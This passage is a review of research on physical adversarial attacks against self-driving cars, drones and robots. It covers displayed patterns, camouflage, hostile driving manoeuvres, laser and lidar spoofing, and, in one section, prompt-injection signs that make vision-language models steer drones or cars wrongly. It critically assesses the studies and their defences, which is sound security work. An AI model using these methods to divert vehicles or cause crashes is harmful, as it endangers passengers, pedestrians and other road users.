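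One simulated hijack took two seconds. The victim's route required a left turn at an intersection, but the attacker wanted the victim to go straight. The attacker's car pulled in front and displayed the pattern for straight driving. When the victim began to drift left, the display switched to a pattern that steered it gently right to cancel the drift. After the victim crossed the intersection, the display returned to the pattern for straight driving, and the victim reached the attacker's destination.

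In the main tests, the attacker had the model's parameters but no access to the victim's planned route or the model's outputs during the drive. Sun and colleagues call this grey-box and assume that an attacker could infer or obtain the model from the make of the car. This would be easier for a published research model than for a commercial one.

### How often the hijack worked in simulation

The tests used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The team made three hostile versions of each of 13 ordinary routes, with one, two and three intersections. At every intersection, the hostile route took a different direction from the original. A hijack counted as successful if the victim came within a few metres of the attacker's destination before a time limit. With each model, the hijack succeeded on 34 of the 39 hostile routes.

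| Intersections on the route | SimLingo hijacks | TCP hijacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| 2 | 12 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| 3 | 10 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| All routes | 34 of 39 | 34 of 39 |

Across both models, success fell from 25 of 26 runs on the shortest routes to 20 of 26 on those with three intersections. Each additional intersection gives the victim another chance to return to its own route. If the attack has an equal and independent chance of success at each intersection, the three-intersection result implies a chance of about 92 per cent at each one, and the attack would succeed on about 42 per cent of routes with ten intersections. This extrapolation is rough because it rests on 26 runs, but most journeys across a city have more than three intersections.

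Sun and colleagues attribute most failures to the environment. Some were simulator crashes, which are not evidence of how well the attack works. In others, traffic lights or other vehicles separated the two cars, or the road was too narrow for the formation. These problems would also affect a real attacker.

The victim's steering changed in the intended direction after only about three-quarters of the pattern changes. The hijacks succeeded more often than that, which would be expected if the feedback loop corrected earlier failures. But the paper reports no simulated runs without feedback, so the loop's contribution is unknown. The paper also reports no hijack attempts with a blank display. A learned driving model may tend to follow the car ahead, especially at an intersection, and that tendency, rather than the pattern, could explain some of the successes.

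The team ran SimLingo on one hostile route under 14 combinations of weather and light, and the victim followed the whole route in 11. Two of the failures came in heavy rain, at noon and at sunset, when water blurred the camera's view of the pattern. The third came at a cloudy sunset, when the attacker's car turned in the intersection and the low sun reflected off its back, changing the colours that reached the victim's camera. Light, medium and heavy traffic made no difference. Because the team used only one route, the results may partly reflect that particular road and intersection.

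The attack was also meant to be inconspicuous. The team compared the hijacked car's driving with how the same car drove when they deliberately sent it along the hostile route. Under attack, its path curved no more sharply and it braked hard less often. It ran no red lights, but it failed to stop properly at two of the five stop signs, where it stopped behind the attacker's car and then followed it across the line. A human driver who did this would hardly attract attention. The team measured only the car's movement and included no passengers, who might have noticed the wrong street names or a different route on a screen.

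The transfer tests were narrow. Sun and colleagues made patterns on one version of TCP and used them against two others, which had different parameters and some different components but used the same type of image-processing network. One victim followed all four test routes to the end, while the other completed two and covered 89 and 79 per cent of the remaining two. Sun and colleagues nevertheless describe this as 100 per cent compliance. They did not test patterns made for TCP on SimLingo, or the reverse, which would be closer to the position of an attacker who doesn't know what the victim runs. The simulated victims also had little protection, although a filter that smooths suspicious parts of the image reduced successful attacks on one-intersection routes from 13 of 14 to 9.

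### The indoor test of JackZebra

The physical test was much simpler than the simulation. Two small model cars drove indoors, one behind the other, and the front car had a phone screen on its back. The rear car, the victim, sent its camera images over a wireless network to a server, which ran TCP and returned steering commands. The researchers had programmed the victim to always drive straight ahead.

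In one room, the phone displayed three patterns in turn. The victim's steering angle averaged 20.5 degrees left during the left pattern, 5.3 degrees left during the straight pattern, and 13.1 degrees right during the right pattern. In the other room, the steering averaged 10.0 degrees right during a right pattern and returned almost to zero during a straight one. Without a pattern, the average stayed within 1.5 degrees of straight in both rooms. The changes are large and mostly in the intended direction, so a pattern on a real screen, seen through a real camera, can influence this model's steering.

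The test does not show a hijack. The victim had no destination and no turns to take, so the attack could not divert it from a route, and the patterns did not have to overcome a conflicting navigation instruction. The researchers had also fixed the sequence of patterns in advance, so the display did not respond to the victim. They therefore did not physically test the feedback loop, which is the main new element of JackZebra. The two runs lasted about 18 and 12 seconds, without the sunlight, rain and other traffic that interfered with the attack in simulation.

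### Camouflage that depends on the viewing angle

JackZebra needs a display, several sensors and software that reacts during the drive. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces all of this with a fixed pattern on a vehicle's bodywork. The attack uses the victim's own motion: as the victim passes the patterned vehicle, the viewing angle changes and the pattern looks different in each frame. Designers of physical attacks usually average over this variation, but Ju and colleagues look for a pattern whose effect grows as the angle changes.

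The attack targets a car with separate software for each stage of driving. A detector estimates a three-dimensional box around every nearby vehicle, a tracker links the boxes from successive frames, a predictor extends each track into the future, and a planner keeps the car clear of the predicted paths. The tracker smooths out isolated errors, but the camouflage on the attacker's vehicle shifts its box sideways a little further in each frame, and the tracker registers the steady shift as movement. The predictor then predicts that the vehicle will cut in, and the planner brakes hard or abandons an overtaking manoeuvre. Even a parked vehicle with the camouflage could have the same effect on passing traffic.

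Ju and colleagues selected 220 scenarios from nuScenes, a public collection of recordings from cars with several cameras, and used software to draw the camouflage onto a vehicle in each. They ran the altered images through three detectors and two sets of tracking, prediction and planning software. An attack counted as successful if the planned braking reached at least 3 metres per second squared within three frames.

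The most informative tests used separate scenes for design and evaluation. Averaged over the three detectors, the box had moved 0.12 metres in the first frame, 0.29 in the second and 0.52 in the third. Hard braking followed in 55.3 per cent of cases with one set of downstream software and 62.2 per cent with the other. The highest single result was 66.7 per cent.

The paper's headline figure, 87.5 per cent, comes from a different kind of test, in which the team designed and evaluated the pattern on the same eight scenes with vans and the attack succeeded in seven. This result would be relevant to an attacker preparing for one particular place and encounter, but it doesn't indicate how well a painted van would do in ordinary traffic.

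Even the lower rates apply to favourable encounters. The team chose scenes in which the camouflaged vehicle was in front of the victim, continuously visible and close to its intended path, and in which the viewing angle changed a lot. Without the viewing-angle requirement, success against one detector fell from 57.5 to 35.0 per cent with the first set of downstream software and from 65.0 to 51.7 per cent with the second. This drop supports the team's explanation of how the attack works, but it also means many ordinary encounters would give weaker results. A pattern designed for a single scene also worked better at close range, in bright light and at low relative speed.

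The attack depends strongly on knowledge of the detector. By the third frame, a pattern had shifted the box by 0.43 to 0.68 metres on the detector it was made for, but by no more than 0.13 metres on any other. Moving a pattern to a different type of vehicle weakened the attack much less, leaving a shift of about 0.35 metres. Since nobody can adjust paint during the encounter, the attacker would need the target's detector, or one very like it, before painting the car.

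The study tested the camouflage only in altered recordings, not on a real vehicle. If the planner brakes, the next recorded frame still shows the view from the original car, which did not brake. The results therefore cover the decision to brake but not what happens afterwards, when the distance and viewing angle would change and the illusion might disappear.

### Readable text aimed at vision-language models

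Some newer robots use a *vision-language model*, a language model that accepts images as well as text, to interpret a scene and decide what to do. Such a model can read signs and may treat their words as instructions. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*, where text from an untrusted source enters a model's input and changes its behaviour. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) studied how to do this with signs in a robot's surroundings. People can read these signs too, whereas the patterns on a screen or on camouflaged bodywork look meaningless to them.

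In one of three simulated tasks, the police send a drone to find a missing patrol car, and the attacker places text on top of a decoy car so that the drone follows it instead. This is the only one of the three tasks in which the attacker's vehicle carries the misleading object. In another, a drone has to make an emergency landing and must choose between an empty roof and a crowded one, and the attacker has put up a sign on the crowded roof. In the driving task, the attacker uses a sign to try to make a car that has stopped for pedestrians move on.

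Displaying a command did not always work. The driving model correctly stayed where it was when shown a sign with a command to proceed, but it moved when the same word appeared in slightly different colours. Burbano and colleagues therefore searched for wording and appearance together. A second language model proposed short phrases and used the results to propose others. The researchers then tested combinations of phrase and colour on many images of a scene and kept those that worked on the largest share of the images.

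The attack is black-box. The attacker sends images to the model and observes its answers, which anyone can do with a commercial model available online. The attacker also knows the robot's task and the developers' standing instructions to the model. Burbano and colleagues argue that such instructions often appear in documentation or leak. This is still inside information, though it is a weaker requirement than full access to a detector.

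The team tested GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, and InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller model with published parameters. The table gives the percentage of images for which each model chose the attacker's answer. The search for the signs had not used any of these images.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone finds a patrol car | 0.0 | 91.0 | 15.0 | 66.5 |
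| Drone lands on a roof | 0.0 | 71.4 | 21.9 | 52.2 |
| Car waits for pedestrians | 2.1 | 81.9 | 33.1 | 51.3 |

InternVL gave the dangerous answer in a third of the driving images even without a sign, so the sign added only 18 percentage points. GPT-4o made almost no such errors without a sign, so the signs caused nearly all of its failures. Burbano and colleagues think the signs carried over to new images better with GPT-4o because it reads text more accurately. If they are right, training a model to read better could make it easier to attack in this way, unless developers also teach it which text to ignore.

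On the images used in the search, the method also did better than SceneTAP, an earlier technique that composes a separate text for each image. For the drone landing with GPT-4o, the method's success rate was 72.8 per cent and SceneTAP's was 6.3 per cent. For the patrol car, the rates were much closer, at 92.0 and 77.0 per cent. An attacker rarely knows which image a robot will capture, so a sign that works across many views is more useful than one made for a single image.

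In a physical test, the team attached printed paper signs to the surroundings of a small robotic vehicle and let a vision-language model decide whether the vehicle should continue or stop. They report a success rate of at least 87 per cent. The vehicle was the victim in this test, and the signs did not move. The team tested a sign on an attacker's vehicle, the decoy car, only in images.

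## Movement that misleads another system

The attacker's behaviour can also be the adversarial input. A patch or a false sign corrupts what the victim perceives, but a victim can perceive the attacker correctly, including its position and speed, and still respond badly. The attacker needs no printed board or screen, and bystanders may notice only clumsy driving or a robot that is in the way.

### An opponent that wins by lying down

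A *policy* is the rule a machine uses to choose its next action from what it observes. In reinforcement learning, the machine learns this rule by trial and error, with rewards for good results. An *adversarial policy* is a way of behaving, usually learned the same way, that makes another agent fail because of the behaviour it observes.

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues looked for movements that mislead an opponent in games between two simulated robots. Other researchers had already trained the victim policies by self-play, for 680 to 1,360 million time steps against earlier versions of their opponents. Self-play is meant to prepare a policy for many kinds of rival. Each victim received the exact positions of its opponent's joints, so there was no camera or detector to deceive.

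The victim's policy stayed fixed while the adversary learned, which makes the attacker's task much simpler. When two players learn at once, each has to keep up with the other's changes. A fixed victim is just another part of the environment, like gravity or friction:

$$T_\alpha(s,a_\alpha)=T(s,a_\alpha,a_\nu),\qquad a_\nu\sim\pi_\nu(\cdot\mid s)$$

Here $s$ is the state of the game, $a_\alpha$ is the adversary's action and $a_\nu$ is the victim's action, chosen by its fixed policy $\pi_\nu$. $T$ determines the next state from both actions. Because the victim's policy is fixed, $T_\alpha$ can express the same rule in terms of the adversary's action alone. An ordinary reinforcement-learning method can then search for behaviour that beats this victim. Gleave and colleagues consider a fixed victim realistic because developers of safety-critical systems usually test a model and then freeze it.

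In this black-box attack, the adversary could play against the victim without limit and was rewarded only for winning. Training took about eight hours on four processor cores and used 20 million time steps, less than 3 per cent as many as the victims' training.

In one game, a runner tries to cross a finishing line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normally trained blocker won 47 per cent of games. The adversarial blocker won 86 per cent without ever standing up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

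The team tested whether any strange opponent would have confused the runner. A blocker that moved at random and another that lay limp each won less than 1 per cent of the games. In a penalty shoot-out, however, such opponents won as many as 30 to 50 per cent of the games against some victims, so unfamiliarity may account for part of the adversary's success there.

In a second test, the team replaced the runner's information about the blocker with a constant, typical starting position, so the runner could not see the blocker's movements. This made the runner worse against the normal blocker, whose share of wins rose from 47 to 78 per cent. Against the adversary, however, the runner won 99 per cent of the games. The adversary had therefore been winning almost entirely through what the runner observed, rather than by physically blocking it.

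The attack was weaker in other games. In humanoid sumo, a player that falls over loses, so the adversary could not win by collapsing. It learned to kneel in the centre of the ring instead. One victim fell over in 88 per cent of the games while trying to tackle it, but against the other two victims the adversary won only 62 and 45 per cent, less than ordinary opponents did. It also did badly in sumo between four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues think this is because the adversary controlled fewer of the numbers that the victim observed, 15 instead of 24. The victim's body may also explain the result, because a four-legged robot is harder to topple than a humanoid.

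The adversary trained for millions of time steps against the exact policy it later beat. An outsider would find that practice harder to arrange than the computing power. To attack a commercial robot this way, they would need a copy of its policy and a good simulator, or a great many encounters with the real robot.

### Luring a robot through its obstacle avoidance

Almost every mobile robot steers away from obstacles, and an attacker can rely on this reaction. In *Learning-based Intelligent Attack against Mobile Robots with Obstacle-avoidance* (2019), Li, He and colleagues designed an attack in which one robot poses as an obstacle and forces another, step by step, into a trap.

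The principle is easiest to follow in an older method of obstacle avoidance, the artificial potential field, which is one of the two that they consider. The robot adds an attraction towards its goal to a repulsion from any obstacle within range:

$$u = u_{\text{goal}} + u_{\text{rep}},\qquad u_{\text{rep}} = k\left(\frac{1}{\rho}-\frac{1}{\rho_0}\right)\frac{1}{\rho^{2}}\,\nabla\rho \quad\text{if } \rho\le\rho_0$$

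The robot's velocity command is $u$, its distance from the obstacle is $\rho$, and $k$ sets the strength of the repulsion. The term $\nabla\rho$ points away from the obstacle. The repulsion is zero beyond the range $\rho_0$ and grows steeply at short distances. If $\rho_0$ is 2 metres, an obstacle at 0.75 metres repels the robot 20 times as strongly as one at 1.5 metres. An attacker who controls the obstacle's position therefore controls the direction and strength of the repulsion.

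The attacker starts with no knowledge of the victim's software. It first tracks the victim's position to work out the victim's speed and heading. It then approaches from several directions and records when the victim begins to swerve, which indicates the distance and angle over which the victim can detect obstacles. After each swerve, the victim heads straight for its goal again, so the attacker can estimate the goal's location from where these paths meet. The attacker uses data from many such encounters to fit a statistical model that predicts the victim's next movement from both robots' positions and speeds.

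During the attack, the attacker considers positions it could move to, predicts the victim's reaction to each, and chooses one that brings the victim nearer the trap. The attacker has to stay close enough for the victim to react but far enough to avoid a collision. It measures the victim's real position at every step, which makes the attack closed-loop, but it doesn't update its model of the victim's reactions. The method doesn't depend on the victim's type of sensor because it uses only the change in the victim's movement.

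The 2019 paper supports the method with simulations, under assumptions that favour the attacker. The attacking robot is faster than its victim and measures the victim's movements without error, and the victim moves in a regular way. In a warehouse or on a pavement, the victim would also be avoiding people and other robots, so the attacker would have to distinguish those reactions from the victim's reactions to it. The attacker also needs repeated encounters with the victim to collect its data.

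Li and colleagues suggest a pothole, a cage or an area without communications as the trap. The trap has to be something the robot's sensors miss, because a robot that detects a pothole would steer away from it just as it steers away from the attacker. An area without communications meets this requirement best.

In Colledanchise's example, thieves exploit the same reaction by hand, moving cardboard boxes to lead a delivery robot into an alley. Li and colleagues argue that the victim cannot avoid the attacker's influence because it has to take obstacles into account. But the robot could stop and call for help when the same object keeps turning it away from its goal. The attacker would then have delayed the robot without capturing it.

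### Outside drones and swarms

Each drone in a swarm makes its own decisions by following rules about its neighbours and surroundings, such as keeping its distance from others while staying with the group. If an outside drone makes one member swerve, nearby members may react, and their reactions may affect others in turn. The swarm may then break up or fail to reach its destination, even if every drone perceives the intruder correctly and follows its rules.

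*SWARMFLAWFINDER* (Jung, Ahad and colleagues, 2022) presents a systematic way to search for such faults in the logic of swarm software. It uses *fuzzing*, in which a tester runs a program on many varied inputs and looks for those that make it fail. With a swarm, it is hard to decide which inputs to vary further, because most disturbances change the flight a little without revealing anything new. *Toward Robust Swarm Algorithms via Precise Causal Analysis*, a thesis, describes a measure for this purpose, the *degree of causal contribution*, which is based on how differently the swarm would have behaved if a given object had not been there. A tester can use this measure to steer the search towards disturbances that affect the swarm in new ways.

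*RSFuzz* (2024) also uses attack drones that interfere with a swarm during its mission without touching it. It guides its search by a different measure, how well the swarm as a whole keeps to constraints on its behaviour. Both papers use the hostile drone as a testing tool. The search can show that the software has a fault, but to exploit it outdoors, an attacker would also have to fly the disturbance accurately in wind, near drones whose rules he may not know.

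*Automated Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Multi-Robot Navigation Systems* reports hardware tests of a different attack, in which a tool called Raven feeds false data to robots that cooperate to avoid one another. In tests of two avoidance algorithms, ORCA and GLAS, a single false item could push robots off course or even cause a collision. The tests used two simulators and small Crazyflie drones. The results don't carry over directly to attacks by movement, because false data can make a robot appear to be anywhere, while a real intruder has to fly there. But they suggest that these algorithms can be sensitive to small changes in a neighbour's apparent position.

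### Searching for harmful manoeuvres on the road

In *Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles*, Song, Ozmen and colleagues (2023) looked for harm that an attacker could cause while driving legally and staying out of the accident. They did not count ramming, because an attacker can always cause a crash by ramming a self-driving car, and such a crash reveals nothing about the car's software.

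The tests used two open-source systems in the CARLA simulator: openpilot, which helps a human driver with steering and speed, and Autoware, which is designed to drive without a human in defined areas. The attacker's car had to meet seven constraints. It had to obey signals, stay on the correct side of the road, keep a safe distance and avoid all collisions, and it could never use more than 60 per cent of full throttle, brake or steering. The 60 per cent limit was meant to exclude "brake-checking", where a driver brakes hard to frighten the car behind.

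The victim also had seven requirements, drawn from American safety standards, such as staying in its lane and reacting to pedestrians. For collisions, the team measured the victim's safety margin as

$$r = \text{TTC} - \tau,\qquad \text{TTC}=\frac{\text{distance}}{\text{closing speed}}$$

where TTC is the time to collision if neither party changes speed and $\tau$ is the time the victim needs to respond. A negative $r$ means that a collision is likely. At each step, the search tried a range of small actions by the attacker, rewound the simulation after each, and kept the action that reduced the victim's margin most. Actions chosen without this guidance caused failures much less often.

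The search made the victim break a requirement in 341 of 7,000 runs (4.9 per cent): 219 of 2,000 for openpilot (11 per cent) and 122 of 5,000 for Autoware (2.4 per cent). These rates can't be used to rank the two systems, because the team tested them on different requirements. In 250 of the 341 cases, the victim hit something, usually a third vehicle. In the other 91, openpilot left its lane without hitting anything.

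Song and colleagues sorted the failures into 28 groups of similar manoeuvres and examined the causes by hand.

| Cause | openpilot | Autoware |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's car blocked the victim's view | 7 | 6 |
| The view was clear but perception made an error | 6 | 4 |
| Perception was correct but planning failed | 0 | 5 |

The victim perceived everything correctly and still responded badly in only five of the 28 groups, all in Autoware. In 13 groups, the attacker's car blocked the victim's view, and in the remaining 10 its movement caused a perception error, as a patch does. In one blocked-view case, the attacker's car hid a bend from openpilot for about a second, and openpilot kept going straight and hit a wall.

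Some cases are hard to classify. In one, Autoware correctly identified the attacker's car and a stationary police car beyond it. The attacker began a lane change, then abandoned it. Autoware had predicted that the attacker's car would turn, and it transferred that prediction to the police car. Autoware then drove into the police car because it predicted that the car would move out of the way. Song and colleagues count this as a perception error because their scheme includes prediction under perception. Ju and colleagues' camouflage uses paint to cause a similar false prediction.

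The attacks often failed when conditions or the attacker's movements changed. Song and colleagues replayed one manoeuvre from each group in 14 kinds of weather and light, and it worked in 36.8 per cent of the conditions against openpilot and 22.9 per cent against Autoware. When they added random errors of up to 5 per cent to the attacker's commands, about a quarter of the replays succeeded. They conclude that a human driver who couldn't follow the path exactly might still succeed, though the same result suggests that such a driver would fail about three times out of four.

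None of the simulated cars had automatic emergency braking, which acts separately from the driving software when a collision is imminent. Song and colleagues accept that it would have prevented some of the crashes. They add that standard tests cover only collisions ahead, and that the systems often miss pedestrians and cyclists.

### A lead car that makes the cars behind it collide

Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues (2025), in *D4+*, studied a simpler victim. *Adaptive cruise control* keeps a car at a set speed on an open road and at a set distance behind any slower car. Their version, again in CARLA, was a generic controller written as a formula, with no learned model. When it follows another car, it sets the acceleration of car $i$ to

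$$a_i = K_p\,(x_{i-1}-x_i-d) + K_v\,(v_{i-1}-v_i)$$

where $x$ and $v$ are position and speed, car $i-1$ is the one in front, $d$ is the set distance, and $K_p$ and $K_v$ determine how strongly the controller reacts. It accelerates if the gap is too large or the car in front is faster, and brakes in the opposite cases.

Four cars drove in a single lane with the attacker at the front. The attacker could only speed up or brake, and tried to make two of the other cars collide while staying clear of them. Each controlled car reacts to the one directly ahead, so the attacker can cause a crash without touching or approaching the cars involved. A disturbance at the front can travel down the line until a car further back runs out of room.

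The team searched for such disturbances with general optimisation methods, which simulate an attempt, score how close it came to the attacker's goal, and use the score to choose the next one. An earlier version of the study had limited the attacker to fixed patterns of braking and acceleration. The new tests produced 778 crashes with two such patterns, each searched by two methods. When the attacker was not limited to fixed patterns, two methods found 4,672 crashes across a wider range of speeds and distances. These totals are a poor guide to how likely a crash is, because a good search keeps returning to manoeuvres similar to those that already worked.

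With the fixed patterns, the average speed difference at impact was between 6 and 9 kilometres an hour, and the worst was 25. Most of these crashes would have been minor. The attacker also risked being hit by the car directly behind, which happened in almost every attempt with one of the two patterns at set distances of 2 to 4 metres. Crashes became rarer at larger distances because the controllers had enough room to react. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues suggest a set distance of at least 11 metres, or one that increases with speed.

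### A flaw in the software or a crash nobody could avoid

A hostile driver can also make careful human drivers crash, so a list of crashes doesn't by itself show that an automated car has a weakness. A simple calculation separates the cases. Suppose a car moves into the victim's lane at a distance $d$ ahead and then holds its speed, while the victim is faster by $\Delta v$. If the victim needs a time $t_r$ to react and then brakes at a constant rate $b$, it avoids a collision only if

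$$d > \Delta v\,t_r + \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2b}$$

The first term is the distance lost before the victim brakes, and the second is the distance lost while it slows to the other car's speed. With a speed difference of 10 metres per second and braking at 7 metres per second squared, a person who reacts in one second needs about 17 metres, and a machine that reacts in 0.2 seconds needs about 9. If the other car cuts in at 8 metres, neither can avoid a crash. At 12 metres, only the machine can. If a machine crashes after a cut-in at 20 metres, that is evidence of a flaw, because an attentive person would have avoided the crash.

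Neither driving study made such a comparison. Song and colleagues limited how violently the attacker could drive, which removes many unavoidable crashes but doesn't prove that the rest were avoidable. They argue that a human driver would have handled the bend that the car missed, because a human would have slowed when the view disappeared and remembered the road from a moment earlier, while openpilot keeps only a short history of camera images. The argument is convincing, but they didn't test any human drivers.

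The cruise-control results are more open to the objection. At 20 metres per second, a car 7 metres behind another is 0.35 seconds behind it. If the front car brakes hard and the car behind brakes equally hard one second later, the gap must be 20 metres to avoid a collision. No person could drive safely at the distances where most of these crashes occurred, so the main fault is the setting that allowed such a short gap. A manufacturer can correct that setting, and an opponent wouldn't need to be clever to find the weakness.

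Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues reply that cars with the same software react alike, while human drivers react differently from one another. Someone who tries to make human drivers crash can't be sure of the result and may be hit. An attacker who finds a manoeuvre that works in simulation could repeat it against many cars with the same software and know in advance that his own car would be safe. This difference is real, and it doesn't depend on the machine being worse than a person. But the argument assumes that a manoeuvre works as reliably on the road as in simulation. In Song and colleagues' replays, errors of up to 5 per cent defeated most of the attacks, which is evidence against that assumption.

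Changing the victim and repeating the encounter gives better evidence of a flaw. Gleave and colleagues' blinded runner had the same body and opponent as the runner that kept falling over, but it won almost every time, so the failure was clearly avoidable. Song and colleagues traced one of Autoware's planning failures to a default setting that stopped the software from slowing down early for an obstacle. After they changed the setting, the same manoeuvre no longer caused a crash. They attribute three of the five groups of planning failures to wrong settings.

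Gleave and colleagues chose games with a winner and a loser partly because, in a cooperative activity such as driving, even the best possible policy may be open to exploitation. A car that never relied on other drivers to behave normally could hardly join a busy motorway. Since driving usefully among other people requires some vulnerability to hostile drivers, tests should measure whether the software is more vulnerable than it needs to be.

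### Training against hostile opponents

The obvious defence against an adversarial opponent is to train the victim against it. When Gleave and colleagues continued the runner's training against the adversarial blocker, the blocker's win rate fell from 87 to about 10 per cent. But a runner that trained only against the adversary forgot how to deal with a normal blocker. Training against a mixture of both largely prevented this, although the normal blocker's win rate still rose from 48 to 57 per cent.

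The protection didn't extend to new opponents. When the team trained a fresh adversary against each improved runner, the new adversary won at least as often as the first one had against the original runner. The new adversaries also beat the original runner, so the extra training had not simply replaced one weakness with another.

The new adversaries won by lying on the ground and tripping the runner, whereas the first had made it fall without contact. Gleave and colleagues take this as a sign that training had removed the runner's confusion and left the attacker only physical obstruction, which is a more ordinary problem. That is encouraging, but the evidence comes from a single game. There may also be confusing behaviours that the search missed because tripping was easier to find.

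The same caution applies to any test of this kind. If $W(\pi,\pi_\nu)$ is the win rate of an opponent $\pi$ against the victim $\pi_\nu$, then

$$\max_{\pi} W(\pi,\pi_\nu)\;\ge\;W(\pi_{\text{found}},\pi_\nu)$$

The left side is the win rate of the strongest possible opponent, which is what the victim's owner needs to know. The right side is the win rate of the strongest opponent the search found. Finding a successful adversary proves that the victim is at least that vulnerable, but failing to find one proves very little, because a longer or different search might have succeeded.

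This also helps explain why self-play left the victims so vulnerable. Players that learn together can settle into a state where neither gains from a small change of strategy, although a very different strategy would easily beat one of them. The adversary starts from random behaviour, so it need not end up playing like the victim's usual partners. Gleave and colleagues suggest training the victim for long periods against each of a large and growing set of opponents, so that it meets more of these unusual strategies, but they did not test this.

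For driving software, retraining is only one of several repairs. Song and colleagues suggest using the manoeuvres they found to train the models that detect and track other vehicles, but report no results. Extra cameras might help in the 13 groups of failures where the attacker's car blocked the view. Changing a setting fixed one planning failure. The cruise control needed a longer following distance, although this also gives other cars more room to cut in. Developers can also put a fixed limit on the motion that the software may plan against any opponent. Unlike with training against a known adversary, an engineer can work out which other manoeuvres these changes will protect against. For example, a wider gap gives the car more time to react to any sudden braking ahead, including braking patterns that no search has tried.

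## Light, laser and range-sensor interference from a moving platform

Besides displaying a pattern or driving misleadingly, an attacker's vehicle or drone can interfere with the signals that the victim's sensors measure. It might shine light onto a road sign, send false echoes to a lidar, or hold an object where it distorts the measured shape of something else.

### How interference misleads cameras and lidar

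An attacker can change what a camera records by projecting a beam or an image onto a surface in view. Like a screen, a projector can change what it shows at any moment, but it only adds light, so strong daylight can wash out the projection. A plain beam also has few features to adjust compared with the thousands of coloured points in a printed patch.

Lidar sends out pulses of light and times their echoes. The distance to an object is

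$$d=\frac{c\,t}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light and $t$ is the time the pulse takes to go out and return. If the sensor accepts light from an attacker as its own echo, it records a false distance. An *injection attack* uses this to create measured points where nothing solid stands. A *removal attack* overwrites or disrupts the echoes from a real object, so that the object disappears from the *point cloud*, the full set of points the lidar has measured.

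An attacker can also mislead lidar-based perception without sending false signals, by placing an object in the right spot next to another one. The lidar measures the echoes from both objects correctly, but the learned detector misinterprets their combined shape.

### Why aiming is hard

An aiming error moves a beam farther off target as range increases. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, give the example of a one-degree error, which moves the beam 1.7 metres off target at 100 metres. At 4 metres, the same error moves it only 7 centimetres. The attacker also has to find the sensor, which looks tiny from far away. The camera-based method that earlier studies had used to find it failed at 10 metres in the team's tests.

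At short range, the difficulty is speed. If the victim passes the attacker at a relative speed $v$, with a sideways gap $h$ and a distance $x$ still to go along the road, the attacker must turn the beam at a rate of

$$\omega=\frac{v\,h}{x^{2}+h^{2}}$$

For a car at 60 km/h and a gap of 2 metres, this is about 0.2 degrees per second at 100 metres and 18 degrees per second at 10 metres. An attacker's vehicle that matches the victim's speed reduces $v$ almost to zero and avoids most of this turning. But bumps in the road then tilt the beam, and a drone tilts whenever it corrects for wind. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on lidar, adds that the false signal has to stay synchronised with the victim's motion, or the illusion breaks up.

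### Projected light

In *MobilBye*, Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues (2019) used a drone with a projector to show a false speed-limit sign to a car that a person was driving through a city. The car's commercial driver-assistance product, made by Mobileye, displayed a limit of 90 km/h on a road where the limit was 30. The team had no knowledge of the product's internal model.

The paper describes the drone attack as a demonstration and gives no success rate for it. The measurements used a projector on a tripod and a car moving at about 25 km/h. The product recognised the projected signs from roughly 5 to 16 metres away at all hours, but most reliably in the evening and at night. It ignored signs with the wrong outline, such as a star or a triangle. The projected sign was an ordinary picture that a person would have read the same way, so the product's error was classifying a projected image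 as a real road sign.

*Embodied Laser Attack* (Sun, Huang and Wei, 2023) describes a laser attack on road signs that changes as the victim car approaches. A fixed roadside camera films the car. A small neural network uses the car's place in that image to predict where the sign appears in the victim's own camera image, and how large and distorted it looks. A second network, trained by reinforcement learning, chooses the slope, width and colour of a laser line across the sign. As the car moves, the system repeats the prediction and changes the line. Like Chahe and colleagues' screen, the system adapts to the victim's position but not to whether the attack is working.

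The first network predicted the sign's outline well, with an overlap of 91 to 97 per cent with the true outline (shared area divided by combined area). To test the whole system, the team compared it with a single unchanging beam designed to work on average over many views, using four kinds of sign and three classifiers that had played no part in the design. The adaptive beam caused errors in 16 to 73 per cent of frames, depending on the sign and classifier, and the unchanging beam in 0 to 46 per cent. The averages over the 12 combinations were about 50 and 19 per cent. This is good evidence that adaptation helps when the attacker can vary so little, and it supports the claim that feedback about position is useful even without feedback about success.

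The evidence for a physical attack is much weaker. Most tests took place in the CARLA simulator. For the rest, one person held up a stop sign while another walked towards it with a camera, and the team applied the attack to the recorded video. The error rate was between 44 and 68 per cent, and was highest at night. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists the work as a physical attack, but the attacker's platform didn't move and no real vehicle was used. The team did not break down the results by distance or speed, so the distance or speed at which the effect fades is unknown. Each decision took 0.13 to 0.22 seconds, during which a car at 15 metres per second travels 2 to 3 metres. This delay would matter most near the sign, where the sign's apparent size changes fastest.

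In *Why Don't You Clean Your Glasses?*, Han, Chan and colleagues (2023) avoid the aiming problem by fixing a transparent display in front of the victim's camera. An outside robot would not ordinarily have the access needed to do this.

### Drones that hide a car from lidar

Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Use Arbitrary Objects to Attack LiDAR Perception in Autonomous Driving?*, used two hovering drones as the misleading objects. A lidar detector proposes boxes that might contain vehicles and gives each a confidence score. It discards boxes below a threshold $C_t$, so a car disappears from the output if

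$$\max_{y\in Y_{\text{car}}} C(y) < C_t,\qquad Y = M(D\cup D')$$

Here $D$ is the set of points the lidar would normally measure, and $D'$ is the small set of extra points that the drones reflect. The detector $M$ uses both sets to propose boxes $Y$. The boxes that overlap the real car form $Y_{\text{car}}$, and $C(y)$ is the confidence in box $y$. The attacker looks for the fewest positions where extra points push $C(y)$ below the threshold for every box in $Y_{\text{car}}$.

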